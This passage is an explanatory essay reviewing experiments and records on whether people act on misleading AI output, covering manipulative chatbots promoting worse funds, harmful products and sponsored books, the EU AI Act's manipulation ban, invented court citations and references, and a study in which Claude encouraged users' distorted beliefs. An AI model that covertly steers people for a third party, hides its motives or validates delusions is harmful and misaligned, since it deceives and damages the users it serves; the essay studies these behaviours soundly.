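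The losses were tiny. By the payoff formula, someone who put all 100 units into the worse fund every period lost about 6p on average, out of roughly £2.50. The loss ranged from 2p to 8p depending on the index. Nobody could expect to lose more than about 9p, and people close to the threshold lost almost nothing. Greubel and colleagues have good evidence that the chatbot caused costly mistakes. But a person may reasonably decide that 6p isn't worth the effort of doing the sums, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the chatbot would have caused such mistakes if they had cost much more.

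### A disclosed interest and human advisers

People who got the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Knowing this made no detectable difference to how they responded. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so the disclosure could have given some protection.

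The disclosure was also vague. People didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, and the bank's interest might have matched their own. A disclosure such as "The bank earns more if you choose fund A" would have given them a reason to doubt a particular recommendation.

Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they had to promote, had less influence than the chatbot. Ordinary participants acting as advisers raised correct choices by about 16 points or lowered them by about 15, depending on which fund they promoted. Professional advisers lowered them by about 25 points, which was not significantly different from the chatbots' effect. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so this comparison is imprecise.

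Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued better. When GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness, without labels showing which advisers were human, the AI averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. These ratings accounted for much of the difference in success. The human advisers may also have been less effective because of scruples or mistakes. The chatbot had instructions never to deviate from its fund, while a human could decide that £2.50 wasn't enough reason to mislead a stranger, or could misunderstand the fees and recommend the wrong fund by accident.

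### What did the investors believe?

After people chose a fund, Greubel and colleagues asked how confident they were that they had chosen the better one, how much the advice had influenced them and how satisfied they were with the advice. They didn't ask which fund people thought would pay more. Someone who chose the worse fund might have believed the chatbot's argument, or might have had no idea which fund was better and just followed the chatbot's advice, which is reliance without much of a belief. It would be better to ask a random half of the participants, just before they choose, "What is the chance that fund A will pay you more than fund B?"

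Satisfaction ratings were a poor warning of a loss. People rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically significant, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that companies could audit a chatbot when satisfaction is unusually low. But an average of 3.75 would be unlikely to alarm a bank, even though 66% of the people who gave those ratings had chosen the worse fund.

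### Hidden instructions and imaginary shopping

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, controlled for differences in taste by giving everyone the same imaginary needs. Their 233 participants each considered three situations. Some made shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a limited budget, and others considered emotional problems, such as criticism at work. The researchers designed one option in each situation to be best and three to be harmful. For the shoppers, the harmful options were a product with the marks of an online scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one that looked cheap but required a subscription that would later exceed the budget.

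Participants rated the four options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

According to the results section, shoppers' preferences shifted towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful assistant. The abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the helpful one, which makes the gap 27 points instead of 33. For the emotional problems, the rates in the three conditions were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

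The list of tactics barely raised these rates, which suggests that a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to steer its customers. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among the shoppers, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted when the assistant didn't have the list, and 29% did when it had the list.

However, the gap does not measure harm. Sabour and colleagues had no group without an assistant, so the gap also includes the benefit of the helpful one, which led shoppers to the best option in 31.7% of cases. They also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, though someone who moves from the scam to the subscription may be no worse off.

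Participants also didn't buy anything. Giving them imaginary needs makes it possible to say which tracker is best, but it removes their own stake in the answer, and it is easy to overspend someone else's budget. For the emotional problems, the best option was the way of coping that research links to better mental health on average, which may not work for a given person.

### A book nobody was looking for

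In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants kept the book they chose, so they had some reason to care about the choice. A randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored".

When people used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, about as many as expected by chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The label showed people which books the chatbot was promoting, so vagueness may not be the only reason disclosure had a weak effect in the fund experiment. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 15% of people reported noticing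 any bias.

The chatbots rarely invented facts about the books. The tactics most closely linked to success were describing other books flatly and adding warnings to their descriptions.

It is hard to say that these readers lost anything. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. A reader who wanted one kind of book and got another may have had a poorer match or found a new favourite.

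Salvi and colleagues tried to test whether the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want by offering everyone $1 in place of the book. If it had, more of them should have taken the dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, depending on the group, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction.

That seems right, but people can be convinced of a bad choice. A persuasive chatbot might lead someone to a book that doesn't suit them and also make them more enthusiastic about it, and the two effects could cancel out. Most people also took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few cared much about the book they had chosen.

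The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive chatbot gave it up once they knew. They may have realised that they didn't want the book, or they may have rejected it because they had been tricked into choosing it. To find out how good the choices were, the researchers would have needed to ask weeks later whether people had read their books and liked them.

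Price can sometimes be a better standard. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes an experiment in which shoppers who relied on a chatbot tended to spend more without getting higher-quality products. If two products really are equally good, a buyer who pays more for one is worse off, whatever their taste. But products with similar quality ratings aren't necessarily interchangeable, whereas two funds that track the same index almost are.

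### Making errors more expensive

The paid groups in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues also satisfy all the conditions for showing harm. The questions are about facts, such as the colour of a uniform, so a participant's taste in films doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Under the payment rules, the AI cost each of these groups over 30 cents on average, more than the investors lost.

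Wrong answers in the film quiz were often reasonable bets, given how confident people were. But choosing the worse fund was never reasonable for someone who had done the sum, and people had everything they needed to do the sum before they chose.

People may also need reminders of payment for it to affect them. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the stakes only at the start, paying people had no significant effect on how often they said "I don't know". When the researchers mentioned the stakes before every question, payment made people with the AI say it more often. But the researchers had also stopped asking for confidence ratings by then, so the reminders may not fully explain the change.

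Maxwell Chupak, Alexander Loeb and Michael Makowsky of Clemson University have designed a trial to test how people respond when errors cost more. Their AEA RCT Registry entry, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), describes a plan to have 400 people count objects in images, with an AI's recommendations available in some rounds. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The entry, last updated in September 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results.

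If skipping a task costs nothing, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 33% with the smallest penalty, 50% with the middle one and 60% with the largest. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so following it earns money on average in every group, though the expected gain falls from 12.5 cents per task with the smallest penalty to about 4 cents with the largest. Someone who believes the AI is right only 55% of the time should follow it in the first two groups but not the third.

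The trial therefore depends on knowing what people believe, so the researchers measure beliefs separately by paying participants for accurate estimates of how often the AI is right. The fund experiment lacks this information. The researchers also record whether people look at a recommendation and whether they then use a button to copy it into their answer. However, the main results will combine right and wrong recommendations. To isolate the harm from wrong recommendations, the researchers would have to compare only the tasks where the AI was wrong with similar tasks done without it.

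### Comparing the designs

Each experiment in the table must assign the misleading output at random and include a no-advice control to establish even what the third column lists.

| What researchers record | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief scale | Ratings of products in Sabour and colleagues | The model changed what people say they believe or prefer | That anyone would act on it |
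| Accepted answer | Unpaid film quiz in Marcoccia and colleagues | The model led people to give a wrong answer | That they would do so if it cost them something |
| Paid choice | Sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues | The model changed a choice that people expected to have real consequences | That the new choice was worse, unless there is a right answer |
| Dominated option | Funds in Greubel and colleagues | The model caused a mistake that cost people money | That it would do so with large sums, or that people believed what it told them |
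| Real-world act | Signing a genuine petition | The model got people to do something outside the survey | That doing it harmed them |

A choice between two made-up funds is more informative about harm than a signature on a real petition, even though a real-world act looks like the strongest evidence. The funds are made up because the researchers had to control every difference between them.

### How much harm may researchers cause?

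Ethics limit how much participants can lose in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues, whose participants believed they were risking bonus money on invented funds, write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. They therefore looked for small apparent harms as a sign of larger ones, and argue that a small harm to each person could add up to a large one for society.

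They also distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process. On their view, manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their reasoning, even if the person resists or ends up better off. Researchers can measure process harm by counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies, without anyone losing money. But the count doesn't reliably predict losses because, as their policy results showed, more manipulation doesn't always bring more influence.

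The precautions that protect participants can distort the results. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness because the experiment might have distressed them. This was sensible, but it left out some of the people a manipulative assistant might harm most. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and they may be more alert to tricks than ordinary shoppers.

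Other restrictions probably made people easier to mislead. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could discover the campaign groups were invented. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books online. Both restrictions removed the most obvious defence people have at home, which is to open another tab and check.

Researchers could let people face a larger loss and then repay it. Something like this happened by accident in the book experiment, where participants made their choices expecting a real ebook. After collecting the data, Salvi and colleagues found that they couldn't supply the ebooks, so they paid people the price of the book instead. A planned version could have people choose between funds with £50 at stake and give everyone the better result afterwards. This would mean deceiving people about the stakes, and participants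 who hear about such studies may stop believing the stakes in the next one. It also works only for financial losses, because researchers can't undo the harm of a missed diagnosis.

### The European ban on manipulation

The limits on experiments matter in law because the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only under certain conditions. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

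All of these conditions must hold at once, as Germany's Federal Network Agency explains in *Prohibited practices*. But intent isn't required, because legislators widened the ban to cover systems that distort behaviour unintentionally, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes.

A survey that records only a change of belief therefore can't show that a system meets the test. An experiment with a no-advice control can provide evidence of what people would otherwise have decided. In the fund experiment, about 29 in 100 people chose the worse fund because of the chatbot. It is more debatable whether the chatbot impaired their ability to make an informed decision. It hid its purpose, but people had the fee figures and could have done the sum.

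Significant harm is the criterion that the fund experiment is furthest from meeting, because 6p is a trivial amount. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots changed far more choices but caused no clear harm, and the harm in Sabour and colleagues' experiment was imaginary.

The Act doesn't require the harm to have happened already, though, and Recital 29 in its preamble includes harms that build up over time. Fund fees, for example, can cause this kind of harm. If £10,000 grows by 4.8% a year after fees, it becomes about £40,800 in 30 years. If fees are half a percentage point higher, it grows by 4.3% a year and becomes about £35,400. A chatbot that steered someone into the second fund would cost them over £5,000, although the difference in the first year would be only £50.

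A regulator could therefore use an experiment as evidence of causation and calculate the size of the loss separately. This approach is weakest in assuming that people would follow a chatbot as readily with their savings as with a few pence. With their savings, they might check more carefully or ask someone else, but they might also consider a difference of half a percentage point too small to check.

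Evidence about groups may fit Article 5 better than it fits a claim like Moffatt's. The tribunal had to decide what one passenger would have done without the chatbot, which no experiment can establish. Article 5 also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. The fund experiment can estimate how many people in a group would have chosen differently, though it can't identify them.

Greubel and colleagues propose a simpler rule for financial advice. If two available products offer equivalent benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the lower-paying product without recording a reason specific to the customer. A regulator could enforce this by comparing the recommended product with the alternatives, without proving that any customer followed the advice or suffered significant harm.

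## What is known about people acting on AI falsehoods in daily life?

In the fund experiment, people chose within minutes of getting the advice and stood to lose a few pence. In daily life, people ask chatbots about their own health, work and relationships, and may act on the answers days later, when no researcher is watching. Researchers therefore have to ask them afterwards what they did or look for records of it.

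### Two to three weeks after a conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that questioned people after they had talked to an AI model. In July 2025 its researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, who each chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. Most then discussed a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen ninth of participants talked to the model about a hobby instead.

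Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had not been instructed to give advice but often did.

People who had discussed health followed the advice more often (73.0%) than people who had discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three figures are lower than the overall 75.6%, so Luettgau and colleagues seem to have calculated them on a different basis. They are more useful for comparing topics than as standalone rates.

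Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. Even when it rated the stakes as high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. The researchers conclude that people don't rely on AI any less when the stakes are higher. But the estimated effect of stakes ranged from −0.17 to 0.01, and most of that range is below zero, which would mean people followed high-stakes advice less often.

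The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Those who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

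### What the trial implies about false advice

Reported behaviour is closer to reliance than a trust rating is, but nobody checked what these people did. Someone who planned to exercise more and went for one walk could fairly answer yes, even if they would have gone anyway. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't solve this problem, because the hobby group had received advice too.

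The trial also contained very little bad advice. A second model checked every reply for harm, and the system replaced flagged replies before participants saw them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

The 75.6% is therefore a rate for advice that was mostly sound. People might follow plausible falsehoods about as often if they can't tell them from good advice, and in the laboratory they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. But the people given this advice had weeks to think, ask a friend or notice that something wasn't working, which people in a laboratory don't. They were also more likely to report following advice they had found surprising. This gives some reason for concern because a false answer can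 easily be surprising, though so can a good idea.

Even without the filter, an estimated follow rate from only 22 people could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, and letting them see the filtered messages would have raised ethical concerns. The filter also screened for harm rather than falsehood, so it might let through a false claim such as the wrong vitamin for tired eyes. When professionals rated sample replies to train the filter, their agreement on what counted as harmful was only slight to fair.

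### Invented cases in real courts

Court records provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Language models sometimes invent court cases, with names and dates. A lawyer who cites one in a court document leaves a record of having acted on a falsehood.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

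Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, and courts usually treat them more gently than they treat lawyers. Of the 50 latest decisions in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 concerned people without a lawyer. Most of them received a warning, and none had to pay anything. For the 18 decisions about lawyers, the database shows a financial penalty in nine, from $1,000 to $17,200. Courts also struck out briefs, ordered lawyers to take training and referred some to their professional bodies. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which had decided Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, ignored an argument that rested on an invented case.

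Penalties can be much larger. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay over $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

In a few cases the falsehood ended up in the decision itself. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order in a murky case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The parties in such cases may lose time and money because of an AI answer they never saw.

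A court filing shows what someone did but not what they believed, and the explanations people give when caught don't always make that clear. One New York lawyer said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame, and the court fined him $1,500.

### References in scientific papers

A court case enters the database only if somebody noticed the invented material. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by checking the references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The papers came from three large preprint collections, where researchers post papers before peer review, and a collection of published biomedical articles.

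Zhao and colleagues looked up each of the 111 million references in databases of scientific work. Until late 2022, a steady share could not be found because of typing errors or obscure sources. That share then rose sharply, and they used the increase over the earlier level to estimate how many references AI had invented. By August 2025, the estimate ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in social science preprints. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

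This method can't identify which references AI invented, and some of the rise may have other causes. But fields whose authors appeared to use AI more also had more references that couldn't be found. The invented references were spread over many papers, with few in each, which suggests that many authors used AI-suggested references, most of them genuine, without checking them all.

The researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references remained. Editors and reviewers had let them through, though many probably never looked at the reference list. The harm is also hard to judge, since a paper's conclusions may not depend on the invented reference.

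### Users who told the chatbot what they had done

Users sometimes return to a conversation and describe what happened next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such accounts in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

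The models detected signs in about 720 conversations (0.048%) that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality that Claude had encouraged. Some of these users believed that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that someone they had fallen for secretly loved them. Some had acted on such beliefs by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or moving home. The consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret.

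The 0.048% includes conversations in which the user only said that they were convinced, so the share in which someone described acting on a falsehood must be smaller. A separate figure of 0.018% covers users who acted in ways that didn't match their values. Typically, they sent a message that Claude had drafted, such as one to a former partner, and then regretted it. These users relied on Claude, but the message didn't necessarily contain anything false.

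The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the people who acted because of Claude from those who would have acted anyway. Claude more often endorsed what users already suspected than made something up. A person who thought a colleague was spying on them might have confronted the colleague without any encouragement. Similarly, the chatbot in the petition experiments mainly got existing supporters to sign.

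However, many actions would never appear in the data. Someone who acts on a false answer has little reason to report it back, especially if they never learn it was false. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably lower bounds. Even a rate this low would mean 48,000 such conversations a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

### Loans in a German bank

Researchers can record choices directly by running an experiment where people already make such decisions. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, did this in two branches of a German savings bank in autumn 2021. They offered visiting customers ten personal loans to invest in, with €100 of the researchers' money for each loan. The loans were real, and the researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid.

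Customers decided on each loan, received advice and then decided again. A lottery selected at least a tenth of the customers to be paid according to one of their decisions. The advice came from an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would default, or from bankers who had seen the AI's prediction. The system, which was not a chatbot, gave a recommendation and a risk rating with no supporting argument.

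Among the 130 customers analysed, on the four loans for which an AI and a banker with AI gave identical advice, final decisions matched the AI's advice 68.3% of the time and the banker's 79.2% of the time. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, not how accurate they expected it to be. If so, a banker's name could also make people more willing to accept bad advice. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk where an AI's predictions are unreliable.

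Three of the AI's ten recommendations were wrong, but the published match rates don't separate them from the other seven. A match rate of 70% over all ten loans, for example, could mean that customers followed all seven right recommendations and no wrong ones, or that they followed all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones. The researchers recorded every decision before and after the advice, so they could calculate a harmful switch rate from the data they already have.

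### The missing denominator

The denominator of a follow rate is the number of people who received a false answer. The court database counts only some of those who acted on one. It leaves out everyone who saw an invented case and ignored it, looked it up and deleted it, or filed it without being caught. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = people given a false answer × follow rate × share of errors detected

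In the invented example below, courts in three countries each record 100 filings with an invented case.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to whom AI gave an invented case | 250 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| People who filed it | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Follow rate | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| Share that courts detected | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Courts in three hypothetical countries could catch the same number of bad filings, so that number alone wouldn't tell the countries apart. In country A, almost everyone files whatever the AI gives them. In country B, 99 people in 100 catch the error or don't act on it. Country C has ten times as many bad filings as the other two, but its courts miss most of them.

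*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares the incidents in the United States with the roughly 40 million court cases filed there since the start of 2023, and finds one incident for every 41,000 cases. This gives a judge some idea of how rarely these incidents come to light. But in most of those cases, nobody may have received an invented citation, so the figure doesn't measure how often people who receive one go on to file it.

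The scientific references have the same problem, although we have a better count of the invented ones that authors kept. About 0.39% of references on arXiv, a large preprint collection, appeared to be invented. In earlier experiments, language models invented 20% to 91% of the citations they produced. Nobody knows what share of the invented references authors removed. At the 20% rate, AI would have had to suggest only about 2% of all references if authors removed none, but the equivalent of about 20% if they removed nine in ten.

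Trends are also hard to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), one database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025. It has since more than tripled in size, but the number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI, which would mean fewer people are receiving invented cases.

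Part of the fall may only reflect the time it takes to find decisions and add them. The 712 decisions and the four quarterly figures add up to 2,102, about 230 fewer than the current total, so he has probably added many older cases since last December. Errors may also have become harder to notice. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court remarked in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. An opponent who finds the cited case may not read far enough to discover that the quotation isn't in it.

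Even a real fall in incidents wouldn't show that people had become more careful. If AI invented half as many cases but people became 60% more likely to file the invented cases they received, incidents would still fall by a fifth. This is quite possible, because an AI's good record made people in the laboratory less likely to question its later mistakes.

### What companies and regulators could measure

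A company that runs a chatbot could use its logs to estimate how many people received a false answer, by checking a random sample of answers against a reliable record. To work out what share of those people acted on the false answer, it would also need to know what they did next.

Many court filings are public, so a company that sells an AI tool for legal research could search them for the non-existent cases its tool has produced. An invented case name is distinctive, so a match would be good evidence that the user had cited the case in a filing. Dividing the number of matches by the number of users who received such a case would give a follow rate without a questionnaire. The rate would be too low if many filings were sealed or missing from the search, and some users may have asked for a case out of curiosity, with no plan to file anything.

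An airline has records of both its chatbot's conversations and its customers' bookings. Suppose it tests an update by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version of the chatbot. Each version will probably make some mistakes that the other doesn't. The airline later discovers that the old version gave the wrong deadline for bereavement claims while the new one gave the right deadline, and that 1,000 customers had asked each version about it. If 120 of those who used the old version claimed too late, compared with 20 who used the new one, the wrong answer caused about 100 in 1,000 customers to miss their refund.

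The airline wouldn't have planted the error, and could correct it and repay the customers as soon as it was found. A fair comparison would have to include everyone who asked, even those who never booked, because the answer may have affected who booked. The airline could add a third group that saw only the policy page as a no-advice control.

Most chatbot companies can't follow their users like this. When someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain, the outcome may be in a hospital's records, and linking the two would reveal highly sensitive information about an identifiable person. Sharma and colleagues worked mostly within Anthropic's own data, but privacy restrictions still limited them to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't check whether a user who had ended a relationship in one conversation regretted it in another.

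Volunteers could give researchers permission to link their conversations to later records, such as purchases or medical appointments. The UK trial had its participants' consent to analyse their conversations, but relied on their own reports of what happened next. People who agree to this monitoring may already be more careful than others, or may become more careful because they are being watched. A long study would reduce the second effect if people gradually forgot about the monitoring.

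A regulator may receive complaints and accident reports but, unlike a chatbot company, it doesn't see the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Instead of transcripts, companies could tell it how many answers they checked, how many were false and how many people acted on the false answers they received. An independent auditor could repeat the checks on a sample, since companies have an interest in finding few errors.

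Totals can also identify people if the groups are small. If three users asked about a rare disease and one of them stopped taking a medicine, a friend might recognise the case. A company could withhold figures for small groups, but the totals would then omit the rarest errors, including some of the most dangerous.
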